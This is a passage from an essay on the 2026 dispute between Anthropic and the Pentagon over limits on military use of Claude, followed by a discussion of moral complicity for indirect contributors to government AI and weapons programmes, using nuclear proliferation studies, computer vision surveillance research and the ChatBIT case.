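Michael objected that a supplier might interfere in a war. He said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission whenever it wanted an exception to a red line. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question made him doubt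 whether the software would keep working. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to Claude's use in the operation, and the government didn't dispute this in court.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products an enemy might sabotage. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. He observed that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential, and he offered to help the Pentagon move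 to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic but required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work that same day and published extracts on 28 February. It listed the same two red lines as Anthropic and added a third, against using its models for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. On 2 March, it announced extra wording on surveillance.

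| | What Anthropic sought | OpenAI's terms on 28 February | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surveillance of Americans** | No mass surveillance, even where it is legal | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, in line with existing law | No deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies |
| **Autonomous weapons** | No fully autonomous weapons while AI is too unreliable | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
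| **High-stakes decisions** | No separate limit | No decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules | No change |
| **Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the NSA** | Allowed, apart from the two exceptions | No separate limit | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement |

OpenAI's weapons clause is weaker than the one Anthropic wanted. It applies only where some rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon writes many of those rules itself. Its main directive on autonomous weapons demands careful testing and human judgment over the use of force, but doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets. OpenAI says that its contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so a later change couldn't loosen it. In the published extracts, though, only the weapons directive carries a date. OpenAI relies more on keeping its models in the cloud, where it runs its own filters.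 (The Pentagon had also sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", which the company denies agreeing to.)

The surveillance terms are closer to what Anthropic had asked for, and on paper OpenAI had obtained much of it. The 2 March language covers purchased data, which was Amodei's own example four days earlier, but words like "deliberate" leave the Pentagon room to argue.

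It isn't clear why one company got a contract and the other a ban. OpenAI says it doesn't know why Anthropic couldn't reach the same deal. One plausible reason is that OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and wrote its limits largely as interpretations of the law, which let Hegseth say that no supplier had overruled him. Personal hostility may have mattered too. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei had called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". He apologised for the message's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

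Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here." If the Pentagon had been as sure of its other vendors as Hegseth claimed, Michael would have had little reason to keep negotiating.

### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. By 1 May, SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle had signed agreements to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". DefenseScoop couldn't establish whether all eight already had permission to operate there.

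On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on the Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs and officers use to analyse intelligence and find targets, had moved months earlier. So the Pentagon found a new supplier in a day and replaced the old one in about seven months, roughly a month later than planned.

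Those seven months don't measure how much the refusal delayed military AI, because Anthropic went on supplying Claude. On 5 March Amodei offered it at a nominal price, with engineers to support it, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed. Brianna Rosen, who studies technology policy at Oxford, noted reports that the Pentagon was relying extensively on Anthropic's products when it announced the change. Stopping overnight might have left a serious gap. Anthropic took care to avoid one, so its case is weak evidence of what a sudden withdrawal would do.

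Outsiders don't know whether the replacements are as good as Claude. Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. But he had led the negotiations with Anthropic, which gave him a reason to favour the replacements, and the soldiers may have been comparing a new model with an old one. Another official told Vincent anonymously that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much as four hours on government systems, but blamed the lack of tools such as AI agents on GenAI.mil, which would slow down any model. A useful test would give the old and new systems the same military tasks, but the Pentagon has published no such test.

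It's also impossible to tell whether the other companies would have accepted looser terms if Anthropic had given in. OpenAI's second version appeared during a public row about surveillance and addressed the legal gap Amodei had described. This suggests that the refusal helped to tighten OpenAI's terms, although OpenAI might have asked for the clause anyway. Google's later agreement is evidence against such an effect, since the company reportedly promised to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If Google took over work that Claude had done, the refusal may have moved that work to a supplier with fewer limits.

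The dispute made the next refusal less effective. Michael told CNBC in May that the Pentagon had learned "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Suppose each supplier has a 70 per cent chance of refusing a given dangerous request. The chance that all of them refuse is 24 per cent with four suppliers and 6 per cent with eight. The 70 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that companies decide independently. If each is waiting to see whether another will refuse first, one refusal could make the others much more likely to refuse too.

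### A penalty as well as a lost contract

Anthropic risked losing more than the contract. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor but had tried to do much more. Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and billions of dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner switched from Claude to a rival model on a civilian contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

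The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to challenge it in two courts. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system. Judge Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, and noted undisputed evidence that the company couldn't alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

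The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (25 September 2026). The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude itself. It said the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade group that backed Anthropic. On this reading, a company can be a supply chain risk without any bad motive.

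Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive, subversive acts, not restrictions that a contractor states openly. Bot Mutiny reports that she also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would, like Anthropic, have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, argues that a company may decline military business but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This argument would be strong against a supplier that threatened to cut off a model during a battle, but it is much weaker against one that stated its limits before signing, couldn't switch the model off and offered to help replace it.

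The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties filed a brief supporting the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent (2026), *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). While the ruling stands, an American company that refuses the Pentagon's terms risks a penalty that could cost it far more than the contract.

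### Google and Project Maven

Google turned down Pentagon work in 2018 and suffered no such penalty. The work was for Project Maven, which the Pentagon had started in 2017 and which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. After staff learned that Google was involved, thousands signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 managers told employees that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A few days later the company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

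Project Maven continued after Google left. Reporters found in December 2019 that Palantir had taken over Google's part. Google's contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, while by May 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to roughly $1.3 billion. The Maven Smart System, which switched from Claude to other models in 2026, grew out of the same project. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025, and in 2026 it was one of the eight companies with classified agreements.

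Judged only by its effect on Maven, the protest failed, although the handover may have delayed the Pentagon by some months. It had more effect on Google. For more than six years, the company had a public rule against building weapons, which its engineers could cite to their managers. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, perhaps partly to reassure engineers like them. The January 2026 memorandum that demanded "any lawful use" has a section on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Officials had less reason to reassure reluctant engineers once several companies were competing for the work.

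The two refusals also began differently. Google's managers gave in to pressure from employees whose departure would have harmed the company, while Anthropic's leaders made the decision themselves. A company that can easily replace one protesting engineer may not be able to replace thousands at once.

### How many researchers would refuse

Surveys give a rough idea of how many AI researchers might turn down military work, but the best-known ones are old. One, published in 2021 by the political scientist Baobao Zhang and her colleagues, drew responses in autumn 2019 from 524 researchers who had presented work at leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 per cent strongly opposed them working on military logistics.

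In November 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a smaller survey of 160 AI professionals in American industry. About three-quarters felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and they were more willing when a project had a humanitarian purpose.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and most AI companies' interest in military customers, so opinion could have shifted a lot in either direction. People who oppose a kind of work in a survey may also accept it when offered a job. Still, the answers suggest that a government would find it far harder to replace people who refuse to build autonomous weapons than people who refuse to work on lorry scheduling.

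Even strong opposition has a limited effect on a programme that needs few people. Suppose a programme ranks every suitable researcher by ability and hires from the top, everyone who strongly opposes the work refuses, and ability is unrelated to opinion. For autonomous weapons, 42 per cent would remain willing, so the best willing researcher would be, on average, about second or third on the list (1 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 2.4). A programme that needs one person would lose very little. One that needs 40 would have to go down to about the 95th name, compared with the 40th if nobody refused and about the 43rd if the work were logistics.

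A programme can therefore usually cope with a single refusal. If the student turns down her offer from the Genesis Mission fellowship, the laboratory can probably offer her place to the next applicant, and few people object to battery research. A specialist who is one of five people able to do a task has more reason to think her refusal would matter, especially if she knows that the other four would refuse too.

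### Putting a number on the delay

Suppose that a more specialised engineer turns down a government programme. There is an 80 per cent chance that the programme replaces her after 2 months. Otherwise, her refusal costs it 10 months. The expected delay is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 months

More than half of that (2 months out of 3.6) comes from the unlikely case in which the programme can't easily replace her. The result therefore depends heavily on a probability that she will find hard to estimate:

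| Chance of replacing her after 2 months | Expected delay |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.4 months |
| 80% | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 6 months |

If she keeps working until her successor is ready, as Anthropic did, the likely case barely delays the programme. With an 80 per cent chance of that case, the expected delay falls to 2 months. Behaving responsibly towards her employer therefore removes nearly half of the delay that her refusal would otherwise have caused.

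Delay doesn't always make people safer. In the earlier worked example, the leading country was 6 months ahead and spent half of its lead on safety, which brought the risk of catastrophe to 24 per cent. If her refusal takes 3.6 months off that lead, the risk rises to 27.6 per cent. If she works in the country that is behind, her refusal lengthens the leader's lead to 9.6 months, and the risk falls to 20.4 per cent. (The example leaves out any safety research that people do in the meantime, which is the best reason to want a delay in both.)

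The sum also assumes that the replacement is equally careful, which Halberstadt disputes. If he is right, the programme loses 3.6 months and also loses the person most likely to stop a bad deployment. Losing her matters most in posts where one person's judgement can hold something up, and hardly at all in posts where she would only carry out instructions.

### Bargaining power, example and influence

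The calculation starts after she has refused, but the threat of refusing often achieves more than refusing, because the government may agree to a limit to avoid the delay. Anthropic had this leverage in the winter of 2025, when no other company's models were doing the same classified work, and three months of drafts show that the Pentagon took it seriously. The company still didn't get a contract. Hegseth may have decided that giving way in public would encourage every other supplier to ask for exceptions. If so, Anthropic's openness about its red lines made the Pentagon less likely to accept them. But a company has little bargaining power if it has never refused anything.

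A refusal also affects people who weren't part of the negotiation. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies backed Anthropic in the California case. In the appeals court, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, even though OpenAI had already signed with the Pentagon. Such people might press their own managers for firmer limits, as Google's staff did in 2018. But their managers have also seen what happened to Anthropic. The company argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling leaves American firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. So far the threat hasn't left the Pentagon short of suppliers, since eight companies signed within about nine weeks of the ban. But it might lead companies to keep their objections private or never raise them.

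Refusing can also mean losing influence over what happens next. OpenAI said the Pentagon planned a working group in which leaders of AI laboratories would discuss privacy and new capabilities with officials. A company outside the Pentagon's supply chain will find it harder to shape those discussions. But Anthropic gave up less influence than it may seem. If it had accepted all lawful uses of Claude, it would have stayed in the supply chain without the two limits it cared about most, and it couldn't see how soldiers used Claude anyway.

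Anthropic didn't lose all its influence, either. In April, it briefed senior officials on its new model, Mythos, and Amodei held talks at the White House about working together. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly already using the model. The government could do without Claude for its classified paperwork and targeting systems, but it wanted Mythos for finding weaknesses in software, and for a time it had no good substitute. A contributor who has something officials can't yet get elsewhere can refuse one use and still expect them to talk to her about another. Whether helping is wrong when somebody else would have done the same work is a separate, moral question.

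## Responsibility for indirect contributions

The British philosopher Bernard Williams took up this question in a 1973 essay against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* retells one of his two examples. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. He also knows that the job would otherwise go to someone with no scruples, who would probably advance the research faster.

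A utilitarian will tell George to take the job. His family would be better off, and the weapons would arrive later, so taking the job would improve safety.

Williams thought this answer was wrong and far too easy. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) separates his two complaints. The first is that utilitarians make George responsible for too much, because they blame him for what his rival would do as if he had done it himself. The second concerns integrity, by which Williams meant living by one's own deepest commitments. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons, and that commitment isn't really his if he must drop it whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best consequences.

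A utilitarian could try to justify George's refusal by counting his misery in the job as a bad consequence. Williams rejected this argument because, if taking the job is right, George's guilt is a mistake and he should try to get over it.

A better reply is that George may be committed to the world having fewer chemical weapons, not to avoiding work on them himself. In that case the job serves his commitment, and by refusing it he puts his record ahead of whoever gets gassed. People can also appeal to integrity to defend bad commitments as well as good ones, and a chemist devoted to winning the next war could do so just as sincerely.

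This reply works only if the older chemist is right about the rival, and the older chemist may be exaggerating because he is trying to fill a vacancy. George would also have to work slowly for years without anyone noticing, or else become good at a job he thinks nobody should do. But if the facts are as Williams describes them, it's hard to see why George's discomfort should count for more than the lives of the people the weapons would kill.

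George would at least be inside the laboratory. Most people whose work ends up in a government AI programme never go near it.

### Taking part and making a difference

Complicity is moral responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits with one's help. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argues that this responsibility doesn't depend on how much difference the help makes. He observes that the most far-reaching harms of modern life come from many people acting together, and that one person rarely changes the outcome.

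His best-known example is the firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. More than a thousand British and American bombers took part, and about 25,000 people died. If any one crew had stayed at home, the city would still have burned. So if people are responsible only for the difference they make, nobody in those aircraft was responsible for the destruction of Dresden.

Kutz bases responsibility on intention. For him, someone who knowingly does her part in a joint project is accountable for what the group does, even if her part changes nothing and she doesn't want the result. An airman who joined a bombing raid only to finish his tour of duty still meant to do his share of it.

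By this standard George would share responsibility for the laboratory's weapons from his first week, even if he had slowed the work down. That needn't mean he chose wrongly, but he couldn't claim that the weapons had nothing to do with him.

Kutz's approach is less helpful for judging people who assist a project without taking part in it. A firm that sells the laboratory its glassware isn't pursuing the laboratory's project, and Kutz treats such help as a harder problem. If only taking part mattered, a supplier could avoid blame by deliberately not learning its customers' plans.

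Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin wrote *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They call a person complicit if she voluntarily does something that she knows contributes to another's wrong, even if she hopes the wrongdoer fails. In their summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they add that people who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each bears full responsibility for it.

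How much blame a complicit person deserves depends, according to Lepora and Goodin, on four things:

- how bad the wrong is
- how responsible she is for her own act, which depends on whether she acted freely and what she knew
- how much the act contributed
- how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose

A contributor is more to blame if she shares the wrongdoer's purpose, but *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their formula, notes that she can deserve blame without sharing it. The size of her contribution depends on factors such as how close it was to the wrong, whether she can reverse it and whether she helped plan the wrong.

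A contributor's responsibility also depends on what Lepora and Goodin call centrality. They consider every way the wrong might happen, weight each by its probability, and calculate the share in which her act is essential. Suppose an army is certain to build a system for tracking a religious minority. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it will use her openly released model, a 30 per cent chance that it will use a competitor's, and a 20 per cent chance that it will buy a commercial one, her centrality is 0.5.

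The difference she makes is a separate question. Suppose that without her model, the army would have switched to another one nine times out of ten. Then the release raises the chance of the tracking system from 95 to 100 per cent (these numbers are invented too). A utilitarian would count only those 5 percentage points. On Lepora and Goodin's definition, she is central to half of the ways it could happen, so the army's likely switch to another model is a weaker excuse than it might seem.

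They also think a person can be complicit and still do the right thing. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the men who had carried it out controlled many of the refugee camps across the border and took food meant for the refugees. Aid workers who stayed knew they were feeding killers, but they also kept a great many other people alive. George could defend himself similarly. But none of these factors has natural units, so two careful people can grade the same contribution quite differently.

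### Four ways to help from a distance

Both accounts can be tried on four contributions that could reach a government's AI programme through other people's choices:

| Contribution | Does she join the wrongdoer's project? | What does she know? | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published efficiency method | No | Armies will use it, but not which ones or for what | No |
| Openly released model | No | Much the same, plus past cases of military use | No |
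| Cloud services | Perhaps, if she helps run the customer's system | Who the customer is, but often not the use | Yes, by cutting the customer off |
| Safety technique | Only if she develops it for the programme | It makes systems more dependable for any purpose | No, once she has published it |

If the engineer with the faster training method publishes it, Kutz's principle doesn't apply to her, because she hasn't joined any army's project. Lepora and Goodin would probably find little to blame her for either, since she can't know of any particular wrong and somebody else would soon have found the method. Yet she may have done more to raise the risk of catastrophe than the other three contributors, because she has sped up every programme at once. Complicity requires a wrongdoer, and if a race ends in an accident that nobody wanted, it may be hard to say whose wrong she contributed to, so she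 can be innocent of complicity even if her work greatly raised the risk.

A developer who releases a model hands over something much closer to a finished product, which a small team can adapt in weeks. How much the release matters to an army depends mostly on what other models it could use. The best open model in the world will matter much more than the tenth best. A licence that forbids military use is evidence that the developer doesn't share the army's purpose, but it hardly reduces the contribution if nobody can enforce it.

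Cloud services are the least indirect of the four. The supplier has a named customer who pays every month, and its engineers may adjust the service to suit a military unit. Those engineers could well be taking part in the unit's project in Kutz's sense, while a colleague who cools the same data centre for thousands of customers is not. After Microsoft's own review supported parts of the story about stored Palestinian phone calls, continuing to provide the services would have meant contributing knowingly. The company ended its own contribution by switching them off, whatever the ministry did next.

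Safety techniques are the most awkward case. A researcher who wants to prevent accidents might find a way to make models follow instructions more reliably, and a secret police force might then use her method to build a dependable tool for finding informers. She doesn't share the force's purpose, but that settles only one of Lepora and Goodin's four factors. If unreliability was the only thing keeping the tool out of service, her technique was essential to it. The accidents she prevents elsewhere count in the overall judgement, as the refugees' lives did in the camps, but she still contributed to the tool.

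### Civilian nuclear help and the bomb

All of these judgements depend on whether indirect help contributes to weapons or repression. Researchers have studied this question most closely for nuclear technology, where rich countries spent half a century helping others with peaceful projects.

Peaceful and military equipment can overlap a great deal. Hospitals break up kidney stones with a machine called a lithotripter, which needs a high-precision electronic switch that can also detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1998 Iraq, which could still import medical equipment under a United Nations embargo, ordered several of the machines and 120 extra switches as "spare parts". Germany approved the machines, but Iraq never received the spares.

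In *Spreading Temptation*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, under which one country offered another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat. Even help that seems harmless, such as training scientists, raised the likelihood that nuclear weapons would spread.

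In his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, he estimated that each additional agreement raised a country's chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year by 11 or 12 per cent, depending on which list of starting dates he used. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when, according to one of the lists, it started a programme. At 11 per cent each, compounded, the eight additional agreements would make the chance about 2.3 times as high.

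These increases apply to a very small probability. If the chance starts at 0.2 per cent a year, one more agreement raises it to about 0.22 per cent. Help seems to matter, but much less than a long-running military rivalry, which raised the chance by between 751 and 868 per cent.

Individual cases make the statistics easier to believe. Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India used both to develop the nuclear device it tested in 1974. The Soviet Union trained more than 300 North Korean nuclear scientists and finished a research reactor there in 1965. North Korea built on that knowledge to make the plutonium for its first bomb test, in 2006. The Soviet instructors of the 1960s could hardly have foreseen that test, but they must have known roughly what their students were learning.

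Causation could run the other way, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to seek peaceful nuclear help. Fuhrmann found that states already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology. He measured agreements signed before a weapons programme began, which reduces this problem, but a government may want a bomb for years before anyone can date the start of its programme.

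The main challenge came from Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He looked at power reactors, which generate electricity, and compared countries that had them with countries that didn't, year by year from 1954 to 2000:

| | Chance of starting a weapons programme each year |
|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
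| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |

In the last two rows, the apparent link between nuclear energy and weapons programmes rests on only about four programmes (0.51 per cent of the 780 country-years in that group). The difference nearly disappeared once Miller allowed for wealth and industry, and he found no clear effect in any of the nine versions of his analysis. He also counted 28 countries that had power reactors, or had begun building them, and never pursued a bomb. Only Argentina had a power reactor running before it started a weapons programme, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a weapon.

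Miller thinks reactors make a bomb politically harder to build, though he doesn't deny that they make it technically easier. A country with a nuclear energy programme buys from foreign firms, accepts inspectors and depends on imported fuel, so other governments can see what it is doing and threaten to cut it off. In a policy brief, *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), Miller says the threat of American sanctions is an important reason why Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons.

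The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Miller left out research reactors and training, the kind of help India and North Korea received. He also studied so few cases that he could easily have missed a modest effect, as he partly concedes. Small, scattered help may well have spread nuclear weapons while large, closely watched power programmes mostly did not.

Miller's explanation is the part of the argument that matters for AI. Nuclear suppliers could attach conditions and withdraw the fuel. A cloud company can do something similar if it can see what its customer is doing. Someone who publishes a training method or releases a model cannot withdraw it, and nobody inspects the people who download it.

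### From computer vision papers to surveillance patents

Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, offers more direct evidence. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues traced where the field's research goes by analysing more than 19,000 papers presented at a leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* includes a summary from the publisher.

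The number of papers that fed into surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The United States and China produced by far the most of these papers. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents involved extracting data about people, such as their faces, their bodies, or the homes and streets they use. Some papers referred to people as "objects", which obscured this.

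This is good evidence that the research reaches surveillance technology, but weaker evidence that it contributes to repression. Extracting data about people also has harmless uses, such as helping a car brake for pedestrians. The conference grew enormously over those three decades, so part of the fivefold rise may only reflect a bigger field. Some of the patents may never have become working systems, and the inventors may not have needed the papers they cited.

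The police may not have needed any particular paper. Suppose a city's camera network draws on 60 published methods, any 40 of which would have been enough. Each of the 60 authors can truthfully say that the network would exist without her, even though together they made it possible. Kutz wrote about harms with this structure, but his principle applies only awkwardly here because the authors weren't pursuing a joint project with the police. Lepora and Goodin can say a little more, since the authors did contribute, and those who called people "objects" will find it hard to argue that they had no idea what their methods were for.

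### ChatBIT

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers from three institutions described a military chatbot they had built from Llama. Meta had released this model for anyone to download, under a licence that prohibited military use. Two of the six researchers worked for the Academy of Military Sciences, the Chinese army's main research body. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* identifies the chatbot as ChatBIT and its underlying model as Llama-13B, a fairly small one.

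Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) brought the paper to wide attention that November. The researchers had adjusted the model to answer questions and hold conversations on military subjects, but they didn't say whether the army had put it into service.

The licence failed to stop the army's researchers, but it is much less clear that Meta's release contributed to anything terrible. A chatbot that answers officers' questions isn't wrong in itself, and this one ran on a model that was already out of date. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that he didn't see how anybody could keep China "out of the cookie jar", because the country's best AI scientists worked so closely with American ones.

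Little has come out about ChatBIT since. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, still wrote in July 2025 of ChatBIT's "potential impact" on security, and noted that enforcing such licences remained a challenge. Meanwhile, the Chinese army's suppliers turned to Chinese models. Norinco, for example, unveiled a vehicle running on DeepSeek. An American developer who releases an ordinary open model today is therefore less central to Chinese military AI than Meta was in 2024, but she has less excuse for not foreseeing military use.

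### What a contributor should foresee

Almost any advance in AI has a military use. If foreseeing that use were enough for complicity, the inventor of a better translation program would be as guilty as the designer of a nerve gas, and concern about complicity would give nobody a reason to choose one job over the other. But if complicity required knowing exactly who would do what with the work, almost nobody outside the programme would be complicit.

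A sensible standard is how specifically a contributor foresees harm, or would foresee it if she looked. She should ask whether she can name a likely user, a wrong that this user would probably commit, and a way in which her work would help. A researcher who teaches cameras to recognise people by their walk can name all three without investigating, but a doctoral student who writes battery simulations can't. The student knows that the consortium around the Genesis Mission includes nuclear weapons sites, so she could reasonably ask who will have access to her code. If she learns that weapons designers have asked for it, she knows something specific and has to decide again whether to contribute.

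The words "if she took the trouble to look" matter because Lepora and Goodin make knowledge a condition of complicity. A strict reading of that condition would excuse people who avoid finding out. Courts don't usually accept deliberate ignorance as an excuse, and there is no good reason to be more lenient in moral judgments.

How much effort a contributor should put into foreseeing harm depends on the stakes and on whether she can change her mind later. For a student choosing a project, an afternoon of asking questions may be enough. A cloud company can begin with less certainty, provided that it keeps monitoring how its services are used and is willing to stop providing them. A company about to release a powerful model's weights has to assess the risks beforehand because it cannot take the weights back. Before the release, it should pay outsiders to try to misuse the model, and it could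 offer the model for some months on its own machines, where it can still cut off users.

An unlikely use can also matter if the potential harm is large enough. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1 in 200 chance that its open model will enable somebody to start an epidemic that kills two million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths. If the company ignored this possibility, truthfully saying that it didn't expect an epidemic would be a poor defence.

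An engineer who develops a faster training method can foresee that publishing it will speed up the programmes that take the fewest precautions along with the rest. She should give that a great deal of weight when she decides whether to publish, even though she may never be able to name a wrongdoer or a victim.

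## How to assess a particular contribution

If a contributor asks six questions before she signs, she can foresee much of the harm she might do. The questions cover most of what the arguments about races, secrecy and replaceability depend on. She should take them in order, because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary. For example, if her contribution would give the programme nothing that affects the risk of catastrophe, she doesn't need to work out how Beijing would react to it.

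| Question | Answer that points to a safety cost | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly does the programme gain, and when? | A dangerous ability sooner, or wider use of a system nobody has tested for the purpose | The list of deliverables, their dates, and who receives them |
| Who would supply it otherwise, and on what terms? | Nobody for a long time, or a supplier who would insist on more safeguards | The number of qualified applicants or bidders, and the terms they accept |
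| Does it add to capability, safety or both? | Mostly capability, or reliability where unreliability is all that holds back a dangerous use | What the customer has done after a failed test |
| Will rivals see it and respond? | They will see it, and it looks like a bid for dominance | How visible the work is, and how rivals reacted to similar work |
| Who can stop a misuse, and would the contributor know of one? | Only the people who would commit it | Audit rights, usage records, and the name of someone with power to halt the work |
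| Can the contributor leave, and at what cost? | Only after the harm has become permanent | Notice periods, penalties, and what stays behind |

She can use the lead and replaceability calculations to put rough numbers on the first four answers. Her answers to the questions about misuse and leaving show whether she could correct a mistake in those numbers.

Press releases seldom answer these questions. According to the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*, even basic facts about which systems the Pentagon is adopting, and whether they are safe, are hard to find. A contributor should therefore ask for the statement of work and the clauses on termination and on who may use the results. If nobody will tell her who can use her work, she should assume the widest use the terms allow.

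### A scientist in the Genesis Mission

The doctoral student's battery simulations would probably pass at the first question, but the Genesis Mission covers much more than batteries. Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a $293.76 million call for proposals in 21 areas, from advanced manufacturing to nuclear physics. In *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), a former White House official says he thought the Energy Department did "wind farms and things" until he joined the government and learned how much authority it has over national security.

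The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) sets out draft terms for teams that win money under the call. The fellowship may have different terms, so the student should ask which of these apply to the team she joins. The agreement's stated purpose is to speed up breakthroughs in energy, science and national security through "self-improving AI models", a phrase it doesn't define. It could mean a battery model that updates itself after each experiment, which is harmless, or AI that redesigns itself, which Alexandr Wang doubts anybody could control. Her supervisor should be able to tell her which meaning applies.

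The agreement is meant for unclassified research that the team can release to the public. But the department may review the work at any time to decide whether to classify it, and the team gets no access to classified information. If weapons designers started using a student's code in secret, she would probably never find out. Either the department or the institution that signs the agreement can end it with 30 days' notice, but the student can't. If she resigned, she would leave her code and data behind.

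Supporters of helping would tell her to accept, and most people who attach conditions would agree once she had asked who can use the code. Opponents of a race to superintelligence also have little reason to object. The three groups disagree about what "self-improving" means. She should accept the place and go through the questions again if her team moves from batteries to automating AI research.

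### An alignment researcher offered defence money

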